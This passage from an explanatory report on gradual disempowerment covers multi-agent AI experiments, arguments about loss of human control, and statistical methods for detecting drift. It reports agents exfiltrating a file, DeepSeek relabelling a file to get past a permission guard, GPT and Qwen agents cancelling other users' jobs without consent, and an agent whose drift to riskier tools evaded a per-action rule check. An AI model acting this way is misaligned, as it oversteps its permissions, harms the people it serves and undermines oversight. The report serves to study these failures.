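The two rules with no violations worked differently. Under the detailed written rule, agents never tried to send the file out improperly. With the guard that checked the original permission, they tried in 51 runs, and the guard stopped them every time. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the work in a permitted way.

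The other guard failed because some ordinary changes to a file, such as relabelling it, could switch the file's current permission from "forbidden" to "allowed". In one run, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 relabelled the file and then sent it out, although nobody had told it to look for a loophole. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations with this guard, and two of the four models never used the loophole.

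A written rule won't always be enough, as the ineffective ban on collusion between AI-run firms showed. An agent can easily tell whether it is about to send a file to another company, but may find it harder to tell whether its production plan amounts to collusion.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

The delegation study represented several roles, but only one model made decisions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

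With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, three points, on a second task, which was to build a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation. So a model's capability was a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies would work.

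The team's manager divided the job into eight parts, and the agents mostly kept to their own. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program on real data, or to try to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Something similar had happened in Australia's employment department, where the policy team and the lawyers each assumed that the other understood the automated penalties.

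Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, averaged over the models. On the recommender task they accounted for only 16%, so the teams' worse results there must have had other causes too.

Safety improved most reliably when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and gave one agent responsibility for meeting them, with the power to change any part of the program. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did a group chat or having agents review each other's work.

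### Agents that serve different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking. In all four settings, the group usually did worse than a single agent that served everyone.

With Claude Opus 5, agents sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. When the agents couldn't communicate, they achieved 7%. Agents in larger groups were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of 16.

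Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead acted too freely, cancelling or cutting back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Agents running on Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value, so a manager who looked only at the total would have missed the harm to individual users.

The best remedy depended on the setting. A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first helped with the computing budget. For group orders and bookings, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded when rerun with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when rerun unchanged. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

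A single agent also has drawbacks. It has to weigh people's interests against each other, and if it weighs them badly, there is no other agent to object.

### What simulations can tell us about markets and offices

Researchers can restart a simulated market many times to see whether a bestselling product succeeds again, which they can't do with a real market. Hashemi and colleagues found that eight groups with the same songs chose different favourites. Researchers can also change one rule and keep everything else the same, so they can be fairly confident that the rule caused any difference.

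These experiments don't measure how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers deliberately created the conditions for them. Srinivasan and colleagues set goals that no program could meet, and Abdullah X built in the loophole that DeepSeek used. Chupilkin warns against treating the results of the trading experiment as stable facts about language models. The models' ranking changed with the trading rules. Gemini achieved all possible gains with central matching but only 35% in a continuous auction, where agents arrived one at a time and could accept an offer or post their own.

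Most of these simulations also leave out real-life corrections, such as customers who don't come back, employees who complain and courts that award damages, which could make their results too pessimistic. But real agents may have far more money at stake and interact for years, which gives small errors more time to build up.

Field data can help settle which of these matters more, as the study of German petrol stations did for pricing software. An online shop could test for herding by hiding sales figures from a random selection of its AI buyers. A company with many AI teams could put a safety lead in a random half of them and compare how many faults from each half reach customers.

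## Whether drift spreads between markets, governments and culture

Most of the cases so far stayed largely within one market or institution. Some AI safety writers argue that drift in markets, governments and culture could combine, with each making the others harder to correct, until people had little influence over any of them. This claim goes far beyond what the cases show, and most of the evidence for it is indirect.

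### Getting what we can measure

Christiano compares two tasks that look similar, persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob decide whether he should. A campaign can persuade Bob by trying many messages and keeping whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping him decide, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help was good. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with the first kind of task than the second.

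As companies, police forces and legislatures hand more work to AI, the measures they train it on stop matching what people wanted. A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime, but at some point it becomes easier to hide failures and discourage people from complaining. For a while, people notice such tricks and choose better measures. Later the systems become too complicated for people to check, so people train AI to check them, again on something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind their rivals. People also get richer for a time, so there may never be a moment when most of them agree that something has gone wrong.

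In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. If they had delegated it to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, those employees would be doing almost everything in the world and could stop anyone who tried.

An early objection was that people usually notice when an optimizer gives them something they don't want. In the 1950s, the mathematician George Dantzig used a new optimization method to plan his own diet. The computer's first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He ruled out vinegar, and the next menu included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up on the method and used common sense to plan his diet instead.

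Dantzig could check the computer's diet before he ate anything, though, and the vinegar in it was an obvious mistake. Christiano describes an economy where AI systems do most of the work, act without waiting for approval, and make mistakes that are harder to spot. No such economy has existed, so there is no historical evidence to refute his account and little to support it.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, found a different gap. Christiano says little about why the damage would be permanent, and people have recovered from plenty of bad institutions. Clarke suggests five possible reasons:

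- Competition punishes anyone who holds back.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
- Many measures are improving, so it is unclear whether anything is wrong.
- Society can no longer function without the systems.
- The systems themselves resist being changed.

One of Clarke's historical parallels is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

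The evidence is weakest for dependence and resistance, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the main reasons to expect permanent damage. Competition, self-interest and ambiguity slowed correction in the hospital, credit rating and Facebook cases. Australia's welfare department struggled to repair software it depended on, but it eventually paused the penalties, and the software did nothing to prevent this.

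### Many small harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The *decisive* hypothesis is that a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes the catastrophe. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived.

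The smaller disruptions include familiar harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost jobs and violated rights. People who study extinction risks usually treat these as a separate and less serious subject. If Kasirzadeh is right, they are partly working on the same problem as the people who study these smaller harms.

The 2008 financial crisis followed the first part of this pattern. Years of overstated ratings left banks and investors so exposed that a fall in house prices they might otherwise have withstood caused a crash. But the damage was not permanent. The accumulative hypothesis requires several institutions to fail at once, so severely that none can help the others recover, and no case described here comes close to that.

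### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without a final shock or any AI trying to seize power. It uses *disempowered* to mean unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The table sets the paper's six claims beside the evidence from earlier cases.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
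| Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this | Good: hospital targets shortened waits, while AAA ratings misled investors |
| People influence them by voting and choosing, and also because they run on human work | Good for voting and choosing, but mostly historical for work |
| If they need people less, both kinds of influence weaken | Little: Robodebt lost a check when officers stopped reviewing each case |
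| AI can pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Some: margins rose where rival petrol stations all used pricing software |
| Drift in one system can worsen drift in the others | Mixed: institutions have both spread and corrected each other's errors |
| Together, these drifts could permanently disempower humanity | None yet: this is a forecast |

The second claim is the central one. Someone who wants a coffee can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to be paid. The customer has money to spend because somebody pays for their work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that money would no longer have to go to people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

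Governments also need people. They tax workers, recruit soldiers and rely on most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. They think we overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

One argument about culture is based on an idea from evolution. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a successful belief can be. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, a belief could thrive even if it harmed people.

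### The comparison with oil states

The closest existing example is the *rentier state*, which is funded by income from oil or another resource instead of taxes on its citizens. Political scientists have argued that such governments can ignore most of the population because they can pay for an army and keep powerful families loyal without anyone's consent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position.

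*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison with oil states to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for public jobs, schools and hospitals. People there have little say over the government, but most are not destitute. The comparison is therefore better evidence that citizens could lose influence than that they could lose income.

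Norway fits the argument less well. It was a democracy before it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive a change in where a government's money comes from, at least if they existed before the change. But Norway still taxes its workers, and every oil state still needs people to run its offices and carry its weapons, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed neither taxes nor staff.

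### Following one chain

Suppose companies replace much of their staff with AI. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from a few AI companies, which gives those companies more influence over its decisions. It regulates them lightly, and they come to supply most of people's news, entertainment and companionship. People who spend their days with these products grow fond of them and vote against restrictions on AI, and companies then replace more staff.

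The link from markets to governments has the best evidence. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019, while American regulators were considering new rules. But governments can also influence markets. When landlords' pricing software spread, the US Department of Justice sued its maker and several states banned such software. No government yet gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits.

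There is less evidence that drift in a government spreads to culture. Governments have always tried to shape what people believe, and one minister used the media to discourage criticism of Robodebt. But the minister did this deliberately, and AI was not involved.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) starts the chain with culture instead, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. It says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results, citing a 2014 essay. Later experiments on feeds have found smaller effects. Even X's ranked feed, which shifted some views on policy, barely changed party loyalties. Nobody has shown the last step in the chain, that fondness for AI products leads people to accept more automation at work.

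Suppose a market, a government and a media system each retain 80% of their own error from one round to the next (a loop gain of 0.8) and add one percentage point of new error each round. Separately, each would settle at an error of 5%. Even weak links between them can matter if they form a loop, with each system also passing a share of its error to the next.

| Share passed on | Combined loop gain | Error in each system |
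|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.70 | settles at 3.3% |
| 0 | 0.80 | settles at 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | settles at 10% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | grows steadily |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | grows ever faster |

A negative share means a failure in one system improves the next, as when a business scandal makes voters watch their government more closely. At a share of 0.25, three systems that would each be stable alone become unstable together. Nobody has measured these shares for real institutions, or even shown whether they are positive on balance.

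Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to expect drift in one area to come with drift in the others. First, influence between institutions can serve any purpose, so a company can weaken a regulator through the same channels that citizens use to strengthen it. Second, the incentive to replace people with AI is much the same everywhere. Third, a remedy in one area can move the problem to another. If the government supports everyone who has lost their job, for example, it protects their income but gains power over them because they depend on its payments.

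In the earlier cases, institutions both spread errors and corrected them. Banking rules that relied on credit ratings increased demand for AAA securities, so the law spread an error in the market. A court case ended Robodebt, but that correction depended on lawyers who took up the case and a government that obeyed the court. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in roles like these, so past corrections are a limited guide to future ones.

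### Who would own the wealth

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that AI could end wages but not that people would lose economic power as a result. People own the companies, land and computers, and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners. Even if AI systems earned 40% of all income, a 50% tax on that income would raise people's share from 60% to 80%.

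Most people own little, so this would leave wealth in few hands. Davidson sees that as a serious danger, but a different one from humanity as a whole losing control. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument require either misaligned AI or power concentrated among a few people, and estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those.

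Davidson reasons similarly about culture. AI may produce most of it, but people with money would still decide what to buy. People harmed by AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in an economy without wages they would have nothing to fall back on. Large owners can also lose out when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting far richer. Defenders also point out that culture shapes what people want, so consumer demand is a poor check on whoever produces that culture.

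They also doubt that holding a powerful position guarantees real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though kings lost control of the money long ago. This example supports their case only weakly, because kings knew they were losing that power. Charles I fought a civil war over who should rule and was executed. An AI takeover of that kind would hardly be gradual.

Some of this dispute is about the word "misaligned". Suppose a ministry's AI does what the ministry asks, and the ministry gradually stops serving the public. If "aligned" means following the operator's wishes, people lose influence even though the AI is aligned. If it means serving people's real interests, the AI was misaligned all along, and Davidson's conclusion is true almost by definition. Davidson's view is more informative under the first meaning, because it then predicts that the people in charge would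 notice and change course.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs have AI systems that do not seek power but pursue worthless aims of their own. Companies that use these systems gain an advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify using them. Customers prefer AI that plays down the problem. People who object use less AI and control a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this argument more convincing than expected. It relies on misaligned AI, but only a mild form that a company might knowingly tolerate.

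### Whether slow problems leave time to respond

A sudden takeover by AI might give people no chance to react, but Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would give them one, because they could study it as it happened, with help from more capable AI than exists today. It might therefore make sense to leave most of the work on it until later.

The earlier cases suggest that having time to fix an error is not enough. In both Robodebt and Australia's welfare penalty system, someone spotted a problem years before the government fixed it, but the people who could fix it had little reason to hurry.

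*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set in 2049 with the same weakness on a larger scale. Whenever part of the economy visibly collapses, the government rushes to provide relief, but nobody deals with the slower loss of people's role in the economy. The scenario isn't evidence, but the pattern is plausible. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

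Help from AI could change this. A department with a capable AI auditor might have traced the welfare fault to the people it affected within days, but it would still have needed someone willing to act on the result.

### Conflict and backlash

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster almost unopposed, whereas real societies argue, organise and sometimes revolt. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

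Jedlička also doubts that the same decline would occur everywhere, since the United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions. People may react before very advanced AI arrives. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a point at which expectation alone causes enough upheaval to change how the technology develops.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, protest and the checks that institutions place on each other, so the charge that they consider only harmful feedback is a little unfair. They also explain why each of these forces might weaken. For example, a government with AI surveillance and automated weapons could stop a revolt that earlier governments could not. But they never estimate how strong these forces would be or how quickly they would weaken, and their conclusion depends on both. People who resist strongly while governments still need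 them may secure lasting rights.

Conflict doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval, and that people could still lose control permanently. The criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence.

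### AI as one more social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi see AI as less of a break with the past. In their essay *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), they compare large language models to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which also reorganise how people deal with one another. A chatbot's user deals indirectly with the many people who wrote its training text. On this view, it is a mistake to treat these models as agents that will one day pursue goals of their own.

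Farrell and Shalizi argue that the great transformation began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is another stage of it. The earlier stages were messy, and nobody foresaw their results. Farrell remarks in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that this kind of social upheaval looks trivial to anyone who expects AI to threaten humanity's survival within decades, but very important to everyone else.

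Kulveit and colleagues could agree with much of this. They too treat markets and states as large systems that nobody fully controls, and their argument does not depend on AI having goals of its own. The disagreement is about whether the past is a good guide. Factories and bureaucracies changed what people did but still needed millions of them, which gave workers the power to strike and eventually to win the vote. That bargaining power should survive if AI remains a way of connecting people, but the history of the last two centuries is much less reassuring if AI can replace nearly all of them.

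### Experts and the press

The idea has spread beyond AI safety forums. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* introduced it to a general audience and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a milder, more personal form of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots.

Experts are worried about several closely related risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Two of the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm were the centralization of power and competitive races between AI developers or states. On average, they gave these races a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe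 within five years if nobody took extra precautions.

These figures are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment itself. Five years is short for a process that might take decades, and the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. A financial crisis could cause a loss that large without reducing people's influence over government.

### Disagreements about facts and values

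Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers can track how much income goes to workers and how much tax comes from AI companies. They can also check whether governments that rely less on taxing wages become less responsive to voters, and whether institutions correct each other more slowly as they automate. This evidence could show whether the earlier steps of the argument are happening, but it would not prove that a permanent loss of control is coming.

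Other disputes are about what people should want. Someone in a very rich society might have a comfortable income, excellent medical care and a vote that changes nothing. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an enormous loss, even if life were no worse than today, because humanity could no longer choose its own direction. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing might be a grave mistake.

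They also differ on how to classify a world in which a few people keep all the power. Davidson treats this as a separate risk with its own remedies. Whether a few people kept power would make little difference to everyone else, who would have lost their influence either way.

Whether people could stay comfortable without influence is both a factual and a moral question. Citizens of an oil state can live well for decades on what the government chooses to give them. If the oil price falls and the government cuts their benefits, they have few ways to make it reverse the cuts.

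## How to detect drift

Suppose a benefits office starts using software to decide claims, and two years later the share it refuses has risen from 10% to 12%. The rise could be drift, or it could be *noise*, the chance variation in any count. It could also be ordinary change, such as a recession bringing in more claims from people who don't qualify. Or voters may have elected a government to write stricter rules. The refusal rate would be the same in all four cases, so the office needs other evidence to tell them apart.

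### Records from before the system

The office first needs to know how much its results varied before it adopted the software. A refusal rate of 12% is unremarkable if the rate used to move between 8% and 13% from year to year, but it needs an explanation if the rate had stayed within half a point of 10% for a decade.

This baseline has to stay fixed. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* used Bavarian hospitals' results from one year as the standard for the next. That works well for sudden changes, but if an office renews its baseline every year, slow drift moves the baseline too. Suppose an error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a month. After ten years it has more than doubled, to 4.4%, but no month's rate was more than 0.35 points above the previous year's average.

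A baseline alone can't show whether a change in decisions came from the software or from something else, such as a recession. One way to check is to have both the software and experienced officials decide the same few hundred old cases every year. Because the cases stay the same, the economy can't explain a different answer. If only the software's answers change, something has happened to the software. If the officials' answers change too, the rules or people's idea of a fair decision may have changed. The officials should not use the software in their own work, because they might start to decide cases the way it does.

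### A measure the system does not optimise

The English hospital figures were easier to judge because patients also reported in surveys how long they had waited. Hospitals had a strong reason to improve the official figures but little reason to influence the surveys.

The benefits office could get a similar measure by having officials decide a random sample of claims from the original documents, without seeing the software's answer. The sample has to be random because people who complain are not typical of everyone who gets a wrong decision. The office also shouldn't train its software on the audit results or pay managers bonuses for them, or the audit will become another target. An outside auditor could run it, as long as the auditor doesn't depend on the office for its next contract.

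### Holdout groups that last for years

The office could also keep a *holdout group* by having officials decide a random 2% of claims without the software. A recession would affect these claims as much as the others, so a lasting difference between the two groups would suggest that the software caused it. This would also help some officials stay practiced at deciding claims themselves.

The social media experiments were too short to detect slow effects. In the earlier example, a feed makes people more hostile by 0.01 standard deviations every three months. A simple trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this after three months. If none of the effect faded, it would reach 0.2 standard deviations after five years, and about 400 people in each group would be enough.

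In a long trial, people drop out, and those who stay may be unusual. If the system is good, the holdout group misses the benefit for years. If the system also affects people who don't use it, as feeds can, the company would have to hold out whole regions.

A holdout group can also help answer the hardest question, which is whether people now want something different. If people inside the system and people in the holdout group both come to prefer stricter rules, the system is probably not the reason. If only the people inside it do, the system may have created the preference it appears to satisfy.

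### Counting corrections

An institution can have a low error rate and still be losing its ability to correct errors. To notice this, it needs to record when each error began, was found and was fixed. It should also count how often it loses legal challenges on the same point, which would have exposed the Robodebt rulings that the Australian government ignored.

The share of appeals that succeed is hard to interpret by itself. It can rise because decisions have got worse, or because only people with strong cases still appeal. An audit of the decisions that nobody appealed would help. In the Medicare Advantage figures given earlier, appeals overturn about 98 of every 1,000 refusals, and 880 go uncontested. If an audit found that 10% of the uncontested refusals were wrong, that would add 88 errors, and appeals would be correcting 53% of the known total. If it found 20%, appeals would be correcting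 only 36%, even though the same number succeeded.

### An alarm for slow change

Even with a good measure, somebody has to decide how large a change to investigate. Suppose an agency audits 500 randomly chosen decisions every month, and the true error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. With 500 decisions, chance typically moves the result by about 0.6 points in either direction (the *standard error*), so nobody could detect a 0.1-point rise from one month to the next.

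A common type of alarm sounds when a single month's result is at least three standard errors, or 1.9 points, above normal. If every audit matched the true error rate exactly, the alarm would first sound in month 19.

A *running sum*, or CUSUM chart, also uses the earlier months. Each month, the agency subtracts 2.25% from the audited error rate and adds the result to a total, which it never lets fall below zero. The extra quarter of a point keeps small chance rises from building up. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 3.1 points. If the audits matched the true rate, the agency would add 0.05 points in month 3, 0.15 in month 4 and so on up to 0.75 in month 10, when the total would reach 3.2.

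Real audit results vary, and a month with unusually many errors can set off an alarm early. The table's rough estimates allow for this.

| Alarm | If audits matched the true rate | With chance variation | False alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month 1.9 points above normal | Month 19 | About month 12 | About every 25 years |
| One month 1.3 points above normal | Month 13 | About month 7 | About every 3 years |
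| Running sum reaches 3.1 points | Month 10 | Month 8 or 9 | About every 25 years |

Random variation shortens the single-month alarm's delay more than the running sum's, so the running sum detects drift three or four months before the stricter single-month alarm, rather than nine. In a large agency making 100,000 decisions a month, waiting from month 9 to month 12 would still mean about 3,300 more wrong decisions than at the original error rate.

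The more sensitive single-month alarm is the fastest of the three, but it also gives far more false alarms. If 200 offices each used it, they would have about 60 false alarms a year in total, compared with about eight for either of the others. Investigating each one takes time, and staff who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

Running sums are best at detecting small, lasting changes. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a standard running sum with an alarm that is triggered when a single reading is more than three standard errors from its expected value. When results shift by half a standard deviation, the running sum takes 38 readings on average to detect the change, while the single-reading alarm takes 155. When they shift by three standard deviations, the single-reading alarm is slightly faster, taking 2.0 readings on average compared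 with 2.6. Factories therefore often use both.

The chapter also describes restarting the running sum halfway to its alarm level after a repair, instead of at zero. This detects a shift of one standard deviation after about six readings instead of ten, with only slightly more false alarms. It might suit systems like Australia's welfare penalties, where repairing old faults caused a new one.

English hospitals already have an alarm of this kind. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has used running sums each month to check deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at acute hospital trusts. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the team's alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation at Mid Staffordshire. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* notes that the public inquiry into the trust later recommended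 that all trusts have systems giving them real-time information on deaths and quality of care.

An alarm shows that a rate has changed but not why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* tested a running sum on a year of births, in which 27 babies had low scores for their condition at birth, ten more than expected. It advises investigators to check the accuracy of the data first. Investigators in the benefits office could then examine the old case files and the holdout group.

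### When the system chooses what people observe

All of these tests need a fair sample of cases, but many systems influence which cases anyone sees. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. If the software wrongly rejects good applicants, its own records will never show it.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in predictive policing. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income parts of the city had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The survey suggested that people used drugs at much the same rate across the city.

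Lum and Isaac ran these police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police forces. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal. They also simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra crimes entered the data, the algorithm became increasingly confident that most crime happened in the places it was already targeting. A police chief who checked the forecasts against new police records would have thought the algorithm was working.

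Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and used crime reports rather than arrests. Lum and Isaac reply in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked. They say their data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that they chose drug crime because they could compare the police records with the health survey. They add that even accurate data would become unrepresentative if police found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The simulation shows how this loop works, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is in a real city because the 20% figure was an assumption.

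Ensign and colleagues, whose model of one officer and two districts appeared earlier, proposed that the program keep a smaller share of the crimes recorded in a district the more often it sends officers there. Suppose 90% of patrols go to the first district, where a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, and the rest go to the second, where the chance is 11%. Over 100 patrols, the officer records an average of 9 crimes in the first district and 1.1 in the second. Discarding 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's leaves 0.9 and 0.99, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11.

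They tested this on two Oakland districts. By a survey-based estimate, the busier one had 56.7% of their combined drug crime. Without the remedy, their model eventually sent every patrol to that district, but with it, the district's share of patrols settled close to 56.7%. The remedy also improved PredPol's algorithm without changing its internal workings, though the results still varied a lot from run to run.

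The correction works only if the police know how likely the program was to send an officer to each district. Every district also needs some patrols, because no adjustment can recover data that nobody collected. Finally, the correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in every district. If they search people more readily in one district, the corrected data will still be wrong.

A field trial in Los Angeles found no sign that forecasts made arrests more biased. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, without knowing whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The choice between the two was random. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did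 not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's areas, but those areas also had more reported crime, and total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, but the trial's random design makes its result hard to dismiss. The result also doesn't contradict the simulation, because the Los Angeles algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Victims usually report these crimes wherever the police are, while officers discover many drug crimes only by looking for them. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified if forecasts use arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

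The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, whose maps could have had the same bias. Because the two methods alternated within each division, crimes recorded under one could influence the other's later maps. If a feedback loop had built up over the months, it might have affected algorithm days and analyst days equally. To detect such a loop, the police would have needed to keep some divisions free of the algorithm throughout.

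### Measuring the influence of chatbots

*Who's in Charge?*, a study published in January 2026, shows how hard these requirements are to meet. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and two other institutions examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was weakening people's judgment.

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code. A more capable one rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Confirming someone's delusion that the government was plotting against them would count as severe, as would making many of a person's decisions for them. The researchers saw summaries of common patterns instead of individual conversations.

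Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions.

These figures measure the risk of harm, not how often it occurred. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some people, for example, sent a message that Claude had drafted and then came back to say they regretted it. The true rates could be higher, because most people with regrets have no reason to tell the chatbot. The ratings were also imprecise. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test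 on a four-level scale.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase.

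New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest rise, so the chatbot might have become more harmful. But people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it. Or fewer people may have sent feedback about simple failures as the models improved, which would leave a larger share of troubling conversations in the sample. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations. A fixed random sample of conversations from each month would have ruled out the last explanation, and a comparison group without access to the chatbot could have shown whether it was changing people's judgment.

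User ratings can't replace an independent measure. People gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to regret what they had done, but stayed high when people had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its chatbot only to earn good ratings might make the problem worse. Anthropic's training also uses a program that scores possible answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In a test with 360 artificial conversations, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

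Anthropic also says that its safeguards mostly check single exchanges, so they may miss patterns that develop over time. Checks on AI agents can miss them too. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a simulated agent that gradually changed which tools it used. Its two safest tools fell from 72% of its actions to 26%, but a rule check found no violations. It could not have found any, because the rules allowed all six of the agent's tools. Any check that judges each action separately has the same weakness. A comparison with the agent's first 50 actions did reveal the change.

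### Who could measure drift across society

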